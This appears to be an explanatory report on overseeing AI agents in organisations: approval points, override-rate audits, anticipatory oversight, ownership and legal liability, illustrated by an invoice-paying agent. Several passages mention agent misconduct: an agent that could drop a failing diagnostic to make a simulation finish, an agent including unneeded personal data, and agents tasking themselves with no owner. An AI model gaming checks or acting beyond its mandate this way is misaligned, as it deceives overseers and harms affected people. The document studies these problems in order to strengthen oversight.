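Requests for approval should be short and clear, without pages of raw logs. Version 1.5 adds that they should show the risk, and that a company can require a written reason before anyone approves or rejects a high-risk action. It also recommends refusing an action by default when no approver is available. An invoice for €7,200 that arrives at 2 a.m. on a Sunday would wait until someone could review it.

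Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, reduces the number of approval requests that users face. It reads files without asking. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a particular command can be permanent. The agent explains complicated commands in plain language, and a suspicious command needs fresh approval even if the user has already approved others like it. At X0PA, which sells recruitment software, people approve the shortlist and the final choice of candidate. The software gives reasons for its rankings, and users learn where it tends to go wrong, for example with unconventional careers.

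An agent's explanation can help a reviewer, but it can also lead the reviewer to approve a mistake. Bank of Singapore uses agents to draft memos on the source of customers' wealth. People also check the work after the agents have assessed the financial documents and before the memo is complete. A mistaken income figure is easier to find at that stage than in a polished memo.

**Technical controls.** IMDA wants companies to test agents before launch, checking the whole sequence of steps as well as the final result, and then to introduce them gradually and keep monitoring them. Google and three Singapore agencies tested an agent that helped people apply for social assistance. In many cases it included personal details that the application did not need. In its logged reasoning, it sometimes treated them as relevant or assumed that it had to use everything it had received.

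The response to an alert should fit the risk. A minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, while a serious one may pause the agent until a person has looked at it. GovTech reduced the number of approvals it asked of its programmers by letting agents run some commands inside a sandbox, a closed-off area where they can do little damage.

People who deal with an agent should know that it is an agent, what it may do and whom to contact if it goes wrong. Staff who oversee an agent need training in its common failures. IMDA also warns that staff may lose the skills they would need to do the work if the agent became unavailable. This would weaken oversight too, because someone who has never processed invoices by hand will find it harder to spot a suspicious one.

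The case studies show what companies have set up, but they are weak evidence that the oversight works. The companies supplied them, several sell the systems they describe, and none reports how often its reviewers missed an error.

### Auditing the overseers

Version 1.0 told companies to audit human oversight regularly but did not say what to measure. Version 1.5 suggests measuring how often people reject or change what the agent proposes (the override rate) and how long they take to respond. A low override rate may mean reviewers approve everything, and very quick responses may mean they are tired or too trusting. IMDA also suggests looking for individual reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's.

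The override rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the agent is wrong. If the agent recommends paying 100 invoices above €5,000 and the reviewer correctly rejects two, her override rate is 2% whether those were the only mistakes or she missed 18 others. Response times are also hard to interpret, since an experienced clerk may be both quick and right. But they can show that someone who approves 60 invoices in ten minutes isn't spending three minutes on each.

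A company could measure what share of errors a reviewer catches by planting some. Over a month, it might add 20 false invoices to her queue, with a block that prevents any real payment. If she catches ten, her detection rate is about 50%, although with so few cases the true rate could be from about 27% to 73%. Staff should know that the company runs such tests, and reviewers with low scores may need fewer cases rather than a reprimand.

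### Setting the terms beforehand

Approvals and audits react to something the agent has proposed or done. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that reacting is not enough for agents that take many small steps over a long period. People lose the benefit of delegating if they intervene in every step, but if they look only at overall patterns, they may not recognise harm until it has happened.

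The main example is an agent that handles a research-group leader's correspondence. It sorts messages, drafts routine replies, arranges meetings and declines minor requests, dealing with dozens of items an hour. The leader cannot approve each one without redoing much of the work. A monthly summary might show that the agent answered 95% of messages within a day, but not that its brisk replies had offended a long-standing collaborator.

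Baum and colleagues propose that the principal do more of the overseeing before the agent starts. In "anticipatory oversight", she writes a "normative agenda", which sets out the rules, constraints and values the agent must follow and when it must refer a matter to her. Afterwards she inspects the agent's results and logged justifications, and revises the agenda for the next round.

The idea draws on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's older account of how people supervise automated machinery. He divided the supervisor's work into planning the task, teaching it to the machine, monitoring, intervening and learning from the result. Monitoring is the hardest to keep up, because attention drifts and people get used to anomalies. Baum and colleagues therefore put more of the supervisor's effort into planning and teaching beforehand, and learning afterwards.

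They also explain why an agent needs more written guidance than a clerk. They distinguish proximal reasons, which concern the immediate action, from distal reasons, such as long-term plans and values. A self-driving car can brake and merge perfectly but miss a distal reason, such as its owner's wish to arrive safely rather than quickly. A clerk picks up the company's wider aims from colleagues and can discuss them with the manager. An agent lacks this background, and a conversation may not change how it behaves later, so the principal has to spell those aims out.

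The invoice agent's mandate already contains rules and conditions for referral. A normative agenda would add their purpose, for example that the company wants to pay only what it owes and treat small suppliers fairly. It might include an instruction to refer an invoice whenever the records suggest the goods never arrived or were returned. That would have covered the chairs if somebody had thought of returned goods or the agent had drawn the right conclusion from the purpose.

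Two of Singapore's case studies come close to this in practice. Ant International, a payments company, has been testing a system in which staff describe a task in plain language and confirm the proposed steps before software turns them into a working agent. At Terminal 3, a data privacy company, the personnel director issues a new authorisation before each monthly payroll. The authorisation states which records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and the maximum total payout, and hardware blocks anything outside these terms.

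Baum and colleagues identify four ways in which anticipatory oversight can fail. The invoice agent could suffer from any of them:

- **Specification:** nobody writes a rule about returned goods.
- **Translation:** the manager means €5,000 including VAT, but the agent's instructions apply the limit before tax.
- **Compliance:** the agent has the right rule and does not follow it.
- **Inspection:** a reviewer reads the record of a wrong payment and sees nothing unusual.

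The last of these shows that planning ahead does not remove the need for careful reviewers. If they notice only half of the errors in the work they check, they will also miss half of the evidence that the agenda needs changing. Baum and colleagues acknowledge the risk of an illusion of control and present anticipatory oversight as an addition to approvals and stop switches, not a replacement. Their argument is philosophical, and nobody has yet shown by experiment that anticipatory oversight reduces errors. It does make better use of scarce time in one respect, because an hour spent correcting a rule affects every later invoice, while an hour of sampling covers 20.

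### The AI Act's oversight duties

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. Article 14, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

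These duties do not apply yet. The rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both dates this year, partly because the technical standards were late. By October, the standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that the amendments are mostly cosmetic and that the EU has only gained time.

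Annex III includes recruitment, so an agent that ranked job applicants in the EU would probably be covered. The annex does not list paying suppliers' invoices, so the example company could choose its own form of oversight even after 2027.

Baum and colleagues argue that anticipatory oversight is compatible with Article 14 because it is a way to reduce risk while the system is in use. This is plausible only if the company also keeps its reactive controls, since even a well-written agenda does not by itself enable anyone to reverse a decision or stop an agent. Article 14 also requires more than a stop button, because the person overseeing the agent must understand what it is doing.

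The article also leaves the problem of volume largely unsolved. A reviewer may have the training, authority and technical means to reverse any of an agent's 400 daily decisions, but if she has one hour, she can examine only 20.

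## Who in the organisation answers for what an agent does

When one of the invoice agent's payments goes wrong, the finance director will want an explanation from someone who can face consequences, and the agent cannot. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) observes that after an autonomous system fails, the response happens around the system. A person or group therefore has to answer for the payment. They will need better evidence than the agent's own account, and *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) argues that regulators should rely only on records that the surrounding computer systems captured at the time.

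Naming a person in advance may also prevent some failures. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI models write, defend and test, argues that people who expect to justify a deployment behave differently from a system optimised only for a proxy measure. In an example from *Accountability Asymmetry*, an agent has to rescue a failed physics simulation. It could make the job finish by dropping the diagnostic that revealed the problem. A scientist who will have to defend the results has a reason to ask how the agent did it.

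### The responsibility gap

It may still be unfair to make anyone answer for a machine that nobody fully controls. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the best-known version of this argument, which runs as follows:

1. It is just to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and knew the relevant facts.
2. Nobody has enough control over a machine that learns, or can predict what it will do in a particular case.
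3. It is therefore unjust to hold anybody responsible for what such a machine does.

Matthias supports the first premise with the example of ordinary machines. Users learn from the operating manual what a machine will do, which gives them control over it. They are therefore responsible for any damage they cause when using it as the manual describes, while the manufacturer is responsible if the machine doesn't behave as described.

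Machines that learn make it harder to decide who is responsible for what they do. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that she misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the system has changed its own settings since installation. Matthias also argues that a machine that learns by trial and error must make some errors, and that people often cannot supervise such machines because the machines work too fast or have better information. Matthias concludes that society, which is unwilling to give up these machines, must find a way to deal with this gap in responsibility in its moral practice and law.

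The second premise fits the invoice agent only partly. The agent is fast and hard to predict, but its model normally stays the same until somebody installs a new version. A sudden change in its behaviour may therefore result from a decision by an identifiable person.

Lauwaert and Oimann, in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, reject the first premise, at least if it requires control at the moment of harm. They imagine a driver who knows she has epilepsy, has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. She could not control the car during the seizure, but she is responsible because she knew the risk and chose to drive. On this view, the company must answer for choosing to delegate, because it knows that some of the agent's payments will be wrong, even though it cannot know which ones.

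Lauwaert and Oimann accept that a gap in responsibility may remain where nobody could have foreseen the harm. Who is responsible then depends on how precisely people must foresee it. People would be responsible for everything if they only had to know that "something will go wrong", and for almost nothing if they had to foresee the exact error. Lauwaert and Oimann ask whether people could foresee the kind of accident, such as a self-driving car hitting a cyclist. Any accounts office knows that it might pay a bill twice, so the company could not call a double payment by the agent unforeseeable.

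Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) go further in *Artificial agents*, arguing that the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. They define a gap as a case in which blame is fitting but no human can be blamed. If blame is fitting, they argue, there is a reason to blame someone, and there can be a reason to do something only if it is possible. The definition therefore contradicts itself. Their argument depends heavily on how they use "fitting". Matthias could avoid the contradiction by saying only that a serious harm occurred and nobody deserves blame for it.

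Veluwenkamp and Hindriks point out that some harms are nobody's fault, as when low sun dazzles a careful driver, and that others are indirectly the fault of people who were nowhere near. In their example, a machine injures a worker at an industrial plant because the safety officers never put certain precautions in place. They blame the safety officers rather than the staff running the plant, who have an excuse. They prefer to discuss "control gaps", in which an agent has less control over its conduct than it should and so exposes others to unacceptable risk. The people who build, deploy and regulate the agent have a duty to close those gaps before anyone is hurt.

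Matthias's argument is about responsibility, including blame and liability. Accountability in Bovens's sense requires less, because a manager can have a duty to explain a payment to the finance director even if the manager was not at fault. A company can therefore always name someone to explain what an agent did, even when nobody deserves blame and the company bears the loss.

Organisations more often have the opposite problem, with too many people partly responsible. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Lauwaert and Oimann's example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Belgium in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship's design made the danger worse. Several people were responsible, but it was very hard to say how responsible each was.

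### The moral crumple zone

When many people share control, blame often falls on whoever was nearest to the failure. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" protects a technology's reputation at the expense of a human operator who had only limited control over the technology.

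One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot shut off, as it was designed to, and handed control to the pilots. They raised the nose when they should have lowered it, and the plane hit the water four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze. American news reports focused on the pilots' mistakes. But the manufacturer already knew that ice could block these sensors and had begun to replace them, though not yet on this aircraft. The pilots also had little practice at flying by hand because the automation usually flew the plane.

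In March 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Two months later, a preliminary federal report found that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's own automatic braking was switched off while Uber's system was driving. The safety driver may also have been watching a video, which would make her partly responsible.

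Elish infers that crumple zones are more likely to form in the immediate aftermath of a well-publicised accident, and does not claim that every accident produces one. None formed in the 1980s when a software fault caused a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, to give six massive overdoses. The technicians could not see the fault, and the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had already blamed the manufacturer. Elish's cases are a small selection and come mainly from American news coverage, so they cannot show how often crumple zones form.

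AI systems can put more people in this position. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of a nurse who must check a medical chatbot's recommendations. If the chatbot recommends medicines that are dangerous together, people blame the nurse for missing the error.

An approver can be in the same position without any dramatic accident. In *The Responsibility Vacuum*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) say a vacuum exists whenever a decision takes effect and nobody had both the authority to make it and the capacity to understand it. They compare G, the rate at which decisions arrive for approval, with H, the rate at which a person can properly check them. If the finance manager has an hour a day for approvals and each proper check takes three minutes, H is 20 a day. She can check every invoice if the agent refers 18 a day. If a change in the agent's instructions raises G to 60, she has only one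 minute for each invoice but is still recorded as the approver of all 60.

Romanchuk and Bondar warn that more automated checks can make this worse, because a busy reviewer starts reading the green ticks instead of the documents. They argue that beyond some ratio of G to H, checking stops working altogether. They offer no data for this, and a gradual decline seems more likely. A manager with two minutes per invoice would probably miss more errors than one with three, but she would still catch some. Their remedy, which doesn't depend on a sharp threshold, is to make people responsible for batches of decisions or for whole systems instead of for each decision.

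### What makes an owner fair

An agent's owner is the named person who answers inside the organisation for its mandate and results. The finance manager can do this for the invoice agent without checking 400 payments a day, because she answers for a much smaller number of decisions, such as its limits and whether it should keep running. The arguments about control and knowledge suggest four conditions that the company must meet before it can fairly hold her to account:

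| Condition | Why it matters | A test for the finance manager |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Without it, she would bear blame for something she could not change | Can she lower the agent's limits or withdraw its mandate tonight, without anyone's consent? |
| Information | She can answer only for risks that she knew about or should have known about | Does she hear about a new model before IT staff install it? Can she open the original records? |
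| Time | Information is useless if she cannot read it | Does her job include hours for this work, and do they increase when she receives more agents? |
| Competence | She must be able to recognise a problem when she sees one | Can she describe the agent's common mistakes and tell a good test from a poor one? |

She does not need the power to raise the limits alone, and the company may want a risk officer's signature for that.

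*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) similarly argues that people who answer for decisions in public bodies need both discretion and a reason to fear punishment. People in a moral crumple zone fear punishment but lack discretion. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested one way an overseer can lose discretion, using a support system that limited participants to six, four, two or one possible intervention. The number of options did not change how responsible participants thought the AI and its developer were. The researchers recommend giving overseers the knowledge and causal influence that responsibility requires.

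If a condition is not met, the person who could have met it should answer for that. A finance director who gives the manager 30 agents and no extra hours should have to explain that decision.

### Dividing the duties

Other people also control parts of what an agent does. IMDA's framework asks companies to allocate duties among them, and the principle of segregation of duties suggests where to draw the lines:

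| Role | Answers for | Should not |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The mandate, the agent's overall results and the decision to keep it running | Be the only judge of whether the agent is working well |
| Approver | Each decision made at an approval point, given the time and information available | Answer for cases that the agent never referred |
| Builder | The instructions, tools and tests, and whether they match the mandate | Set the agent's authority |
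| Security team | The agent's identity and access, a working stop switch, and the response to attacks | Decide which invoices the company owes |
| Internal audit | An independent check that everyone else is doing their part | Design or run the controls that it will later judge |
| Vendor | What it promised in the contract, such as notice of changes and known faults | Decide how much authority the agent has |

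"Builder" here means the people who configure the agent for the company, even if a vendor supplied the software. The vendor is the hardest to hold to account, because it is outside the company and the finance director can demand only what the contract allows. *Unsafe at any AUC* observes that AI providers often disclaim responsibility for harm that occurs when others later use their systems. The company therefore has to negotiate for notice and records before it needs them.

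### A €4,800 invoice paid twice

Suppose the company has ordered a year of boiler maintenance for €9,600, payable in two instalments of €4,800, six months apart. On Monday the agent correctly pays the first. On Tuesday evening IT staff install a new version of its model. On Wednesday the boiler firm, which has not yet noticed the payment, emails a clerk a reminder with another copy of the invoice. The clerk forwards it to the agent's mailbox, as staff have been told to do.

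The old model recognised such reminders and set them aside. The new one mistakes the reminder for the second instalment and pays it. None of the hard limits stops the payment. It is below €5,000, the order still has €4,800 left on it, and the supplier's total for the past 30 days reaches €9,600, against a limit of €10,000. The supplier's software gives every document a new number, so a check for repeated invoice numbers does not catch the duplicate. Three weeks later the supplier calls to say it has been paid twice.

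The clerk is at risk of becoming the crumple zone, because hers is the only human name in the record of Wednesday's events. But she followed the procedure and had no influence over how the agent would read the email. The finance director should put different questions to each of the others:

| Who | What they have to explain | What they would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Finance manager (owner) | Why she let the agent make payments with a new model | When she learned of the update, which test results she saw and what she decided |
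| IT staff (builder) | Why testing missed the fault | The test cases, with the results for the old and new models |
| Security team | Whether anyone tampered with the agent or the email | Access logs, and evidence that the reminder really came from the firm |
| Internal audit | Whether it had examined how the company handles new models | Its last review and what happened to its recommendations |
| Vendor | What it told the company about the new version | Its notice of the change and its list of known faults |

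The approver has nothing to explain, because the agent never referred this invoice to anyone.

Suppose the records show that the new model passed a test on 3,000 past invoices. The builder had taken these from the file of paid invoices, which contained no reminders because clerks had always thrown reminders away. The builder answers for leaving a common kind of document out of the test, and the owner answers for accepting the test without asking what it left out. Both mistakes are understandable, so improving the test may be more suitable than a reprimand.

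Small changes to the story would shift most of the responsibility:

- **IT staff installed the model without telling the owner.** She lacked the information she needed, so they answer for bypassing change control.
- **The owner skipped the test to save time.** The decision was hers, unless the finance director had ordered her to meet a deadline that left no time for testing.
- **The vendor replaced the model without notice.** The vendor answers for any breach of its contract. If the contract allowed this, whoever agreed to it must explain why.

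The owner's duties continue after the company recovers the €4,800. At 400 invoices a day, the agent may have made about 8,400 payments in the three weeks since the update, and some may contain the same error. The owner has to decide whether to suspend the agent while staff search for other pairs of equal payments to the same supplier.

### Agents without a clear owner

For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten AI governance specialists at companies that were expanding their use of agents. Some companies had created thousands of agents using tools that require little or no programming. The interviewees feared agents "tasking themselves indefinitely" with no clear human owner to switch them off. Almost all agreed that a company should start with an inventory of its agents that shows who owns each one, where it runs and whether it is active.

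The interviewees also worried about a form of the confused-deputy problem, in which an agent inherits its creator's access to patients' health records and a colleague without that access uses the agent to obtain them. An owner cannot detect this from an inventory that lists only the creator's name, so the owner also needs to know who uses the agent.

Elsayed and Jones combined the interviews with a survey of 370 executives involved in AI governance. The survey asked what would help them to trust agents' decisions:

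| Measure | Executives' rating |
|---|---|
| Automated safeguards that block an agent if it breaks a policy | 80.2% "critical" or "highly critical" |
| Audit trails that trace an agent's logic and sources | 76.1% "critical" or "highly critical" |
| Human oversight of high-impact decisions | 40% "highly critical" |

The 40% counts only the top rating, so it does not show that executives value human oversight less than the other two. The survey also does not show how many companies have agents without owners, because that concern came from the ten interviews. Both researchers work for Credo AI, which sells software for governing AI, and their one-sentence description of the method does not explain how they chose the participants. The study is good evidence that some specialists worry about ownerless agents, but weak evidence of how common such agents are.

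### Remedies for people outside

An internal owner does little for outsiders who do not know that the owner exists. Suppose that after the double payment, the builder tells the agent to set aside any invoice for the same amount as another from the same supplier in the past 60 days. A window cleaner who charges €600 every month then stops getting paid. The company has recorded her invoices as duplicates, but nobody has told her.

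Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined whether public documents about agents describe any remedy for people in her position. They studied 63 documents, comprising 46 research papers and 17 other sources such as technical manuals and governance frameworks. For each one, they recorded whether it clearly described certain functions:

| Function | Documents that clearly described it, out of 63 |
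|---|---|
| The tools through which the agent acts | 40 |
| Monitoring or a record of its actions | 37 |
| Effects on third parties | 30 |
| A checkpoint before a consequential action | 6 |
| A checker independent of the agent | 4 |
| A way to reverse or repair the effects | 2 |
| A way for people to challenge an action | 1 |

Many documents described the later functions vaguely. For example, 28 partly described a way to challenge an action, often without specifying who would review the complaint. The only clear description came from general work on AI that people can contest, not from a document about a working agent.

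Shi and DiFranzo conclude that an agent can be easy to observe without anyone being answerable for it. However, they studied only documents, and a company may have a good complaints procedure that its technical manual never mentions. They also chose documents with plenty of technical detail rather than a representative sample, and one person did the main coding without a second coder to check it. Their counts therefore show that published accounts of agents contain little about remedies, but they don't measure how often affected people, such as the window cleaner, get a remedy.

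They recommend basing any challenge on a record of the particular action. The window cleaner would need a message saying that the company had treated invoice 311 as a duplicate of invoice 298, with a reference number and the name of someone who could review the decision. The reviewer should look at the two invoices rather than the agent's summary. The cleaner doesn't need the full log, which could reveal other suppliers' affairs. The company also has to keep the evidence long enough for her to notice the problem, which might take a month or two if she checks her bank account only occasionally.

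### One owner or a scapegoat

When many people share control, it helps to name one owner for each agent. The owner knows that suspending the agent is their job, and colleagues know whom to ask first. A committee can share the work, but each member may assume that another is watching the agent.

The danger is that the company stops investigating once it has identified the agent's owner. Elish's cases suggest that this is most likely in the first few days, when the company has a name but no technical findings yet. Having a single owner may even make it easier to stop there, because the company has already chosen whom to blame. A vendor or finance director who would rather not explain a decision also benefits if everyone focuses on the owner.

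Replacing the named owner with a shared committee would not remove this danger, since people could still blame the clerk who forwarded the email. It is better to keep the named owner but define her role as being the first person to give an account, which should include what other people decided. Investigators can first ask whether she had the power, information, time and competence the role requires, and then whether she used them well.

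The company can also let the finance manager refuse to sign for an agent. Suppose she asks for two days to test a new model and the finance director tells her to install it at once. If she can refuse to sign until the tests are complete, the director must either wait or sign in her place. If the agent then pays an invoice twice, the company can see from the record whose decision it was to install the model.

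## How the law attributes an agent's acts to the organisation

An agent's owner answers to people inside the company, but a supplier or customer who loses money wants to know who must pay. The agent owns nothing and cannot be a party to a lawsuit, so the law has to attribute its acts to a person or an organisation. Many of the clearest rules are American, but the example company does business in euros, and the law of its own country may differ in detail.

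### Why an AI agent is not a legal agent

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on behalf of a principal and under the principal's control, such as a buyer who signs contracts for her employer. This definition comes from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American case law. DeMott, in *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, explains that both parties must be persons, which includes companies and governments because they can have rights and obligations. A minor with basic mental ability can be a legal agent, but a computer program cannot, because it is an instrument of the person who uses it, like a typewriter or fax machine.

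Parts of the Restatement would be hard to apply to a program anyway. According to Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, a legal agent has actual authority if it reasonably believes the principal wants it to act as it does. A court can ask a buyer what she believed and why. It is unclear what that question would mean for the invoice agent, although its written profile would show what the company had wanted.

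Treating the agent as an instrument doesn't help the company avoid liability. An employer is generally liable for harm that employees wrongfully cause in the course of their work, but may not be if a driver hits someone while taking the van on a trip of his own, which lawyers call a "frolic". DeMott argues that a malfunctioning program is nothing like an employee on a frolic, so its user bears the consequences even if nobody anticipated the malfunction. A company might therefore find it easier to avoid liability for a clerk's conduct than for an agent's. But DeMott was writing in about 2006, when programs acted within constraints that programmers had written. Courts may find the comparison with an instrument such as a typewriter less convincing for software that chooses its own steps.

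The 1999 Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, uses the confusing term "electronic agent". It means a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic records without a person's review. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no individual knew what the programs were doing. If one company's agent orders 50 boxes of paper at two in the morning and the supplier's agent accepts, the two companies have a contract even though no employee of either knows about the order yet. The programs are not parties to the contract, and the official commentary describes an electronic agent as a tool of the person who uses it.

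Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, reject some scholars' proposal that the law treat AI agents much as it treats human ones, because the incentives and penalties that discipline people do not work on software. They instead use agency law to identify problems for engineers to prevent, such as an agent exceeding its authority. Much of their solution relies on APIs, interfaces that let one program make only certain requests of another. For example, a payment system can reject any unapproved payment above €5,000, which prevents a breach that the law could only punish afterwards.

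A legal agent owes the principal a duty of loyalty and must avoid conflicts of interest. Desai and Riedl find no equivalent in software engineering, and they want developers to train AI agents to meet similar standards. For example, a purchasing agent should not favour a supplier because that supplier pays commission to the agent's vendor.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known decision on a company's responsibility for its AI concerns a chatbot on Air Canada's website. In November 2022, after a grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the date on their ticket, but linked to a page that said customers could not apply after travelling. Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for flights and applied within a week of booking the first one. The airline later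 admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but refused the refund.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer claimed $880 from the airline over information from its chatbot. Air Canada argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that the chatbot was just part of the website, that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of it against another.

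Rivers calculated that the flights would have cost $979.48 at the reduced fare and awarded the difference of $650.88. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02.

The phrase "separate legal entity" comes from Rivers's summary of Air Canada's position, though news reports often attribute it to the airline. The argument would have been weak even if a person had given the advice, because companies are routinely liable for what their staff tell customers.

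The decision has limited force as a precedent. Business Law Today notes that it did not come from a court, and the airline offered little argument or evidence. The decision also rested on negligence, since Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have a better defence. And the chatbot only gave advice, whereas an agent can agree to a charge or make a payment itself.

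### A limit the other party cannot see

The invoice agent is not allowed to negotiate. Suppose a supplier, who has never seen the agent's mandate, proposes by email a €600 storage charge for a delayed delivery, and the agent replies that the company accepts. When the bill arrives, the finance manager refuses to pay because the agent had no authority to agree to the charge.

If a clerk had sent the reply, American courts would ask whether the clerk had apparent authority. Apparent authority exists when an outsider reasonably believes that someone may act for the principal, and that belief can be traced to something the principal did. DeMott illustrates it with two cases.

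In *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc.* (1917), a record company sent a representative to hire singers for recitals. He was allowed to promise them payment only from each recital's revenue, but he hired them on ordinary terms, with guaranteed pay. The singers did not know about the restriction, which was unheard of in their trade, and the court held the company to the ordinary terms.

In *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express* (2006), a man used a Recovery Express email address to buy old railway wagons for about $116,000, and his cheque bounced. The seller sued Recovery Express, which had given him the address but no position in the company. The court held that an email address alone did not make it reasonable to believe he could buy wagons for the company. Otherwise, even a night watchman with a company email address could commit it to the same contracts as its president.

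The storage charge is closer to *Kidd*. The company put the agent in charge of its invoice mailbox, and people who deal with invoices often settle small extra charges. If the agent had agreed to buy €100,000 of railway wagons, the supplier would be in much the same position as the seller in *CSX*.

However, apparent authority is a rule about people who represent others, and on DeMott's account the agent is only an instrument. A court might instead treat the agent's email as a message from the company itself, which could put the supplier in a stronger position. A clerk's own claim to have authority doesn't bind an employer, because the outsider's belief has to rest on something the employer did. But if everything an agent writes is the company's own statement, the agent's false claim that it may negotiate could count against the company. Vogel (2026) observes in *Your AI assistant is acting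 in your name. Who signed off?* that nobody has yet settled what authorisation means when software acts.

On either approach, a supplier who knows about a limit will struggle to rely on a promise that exceeds it. The company could therefore state on every purchase order that only a named buyer may agree to extra charges, without revealing the €5,000 payment limit.

That limit matters less to the supplier than to the company. If the agent pays a genuine bill for €7,200 without approval, the company has a problem with its agent, but it owed the money. If the agent pays a bill twice, the company can normally recover the second payment because it no longer owed anything, whether or not the agent stayed within its mandate.

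### California's rule on autonomous AI

California bars a company from arguing in court that its AI agent autonomously caused the harm. The rule comes from the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which the governor approved in October 2025. The text in AGORA's *California AB 316* (2025) applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI.

The law was largely a precaution. The California Senate Rules Committee's analysis, *AB 316* (2025), found no example of a defendant who had succeeded with this defence, and cited Moffatt's case as one in which a defendant had tried it. The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that the bill would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The final version lets defendants present evidence about what caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen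 it and whether somebody else was at fault.

California's AB 316 bars a company from arguing in its defence that its agent acted on its own, but doesn't make the company liable for everything the agent does. Suppose a Californian company's agent sends a supplier's bank details to a fraudster. The supplier must still establish a legal claim, for example that the company was careless. The company can argue in response that the AI vendor secretly replaced the model, or that nobody could have foreseen such a leak.

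The foreseeability defence is close to the one that California has barred. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that, under earlier cases, a defendant need only foresee the kind of harm, and that published incidents have already made it foreseeable that agents will exceed their instructions. If courts agree, an agent's unpredictability will be one of the risks a company should have guarded against, and the defence will become harder to use as more incidents become public.

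### Defective software in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proof that they were careless, and it expressly counts software as a product. The new rules cover products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026, and member states must have national laws in place by that date. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* fixed a gap in the original text, which would have left out products launched on 9 December itself because the old rules ended the day before and the new ones began the day after.

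Several provisions suit agents well. A court assessing whether a product is defective must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after its release. Manufacturers are normally not liable for defects that arise after a sale, unless the defects come from a software update under the manufacturer's control. A vendor that replaces an agent's model therefore cannot avoid liability by showing that the original version was safe. A company that develops a product for its own use also counts as a manufacturer, so the example company could be one if it had built the agent itself.

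The claimant must normally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which could be very hard with a language model. The court must therefore presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence as required, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The manufacturer may rebut either presumption. It can also escape liability by proving that the scientific knowledge of the time was not enough to discover the defect.

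The directive would still do little for most people whom the invoice agent could harm. Only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage. Assuming that a defect caused the harm in each case, it would apply as follows:

| Harm | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A landlord's agent turns off the heating and a tenant falls ill | Yes | Personal injury |
| A storage firm's agent deletes a family's photographs | Yes | Loss of data that nobody used for work |
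| A coding agent deletes a car rental firm's bookings | No | The claimant is a company and used the data for work |
| The invoice agent pays €4,800 twice | No | The claimant is a company and has only lost money |
| The invoice agent stops paying a window cleaner | No | She is an individual, but has only lost money |

The company and the window cleaner would have to rely on their contracts or on other national law, which the directive leaves in place.

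### Regulators and "rogue" agents

Regulators can also act against companies without waiting for an injured person to sue. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), discussed agents at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that he promised to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". He argued that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He added that when companies had claimed an AI system escaped human control, audit trails later showed that it had done what it was told.

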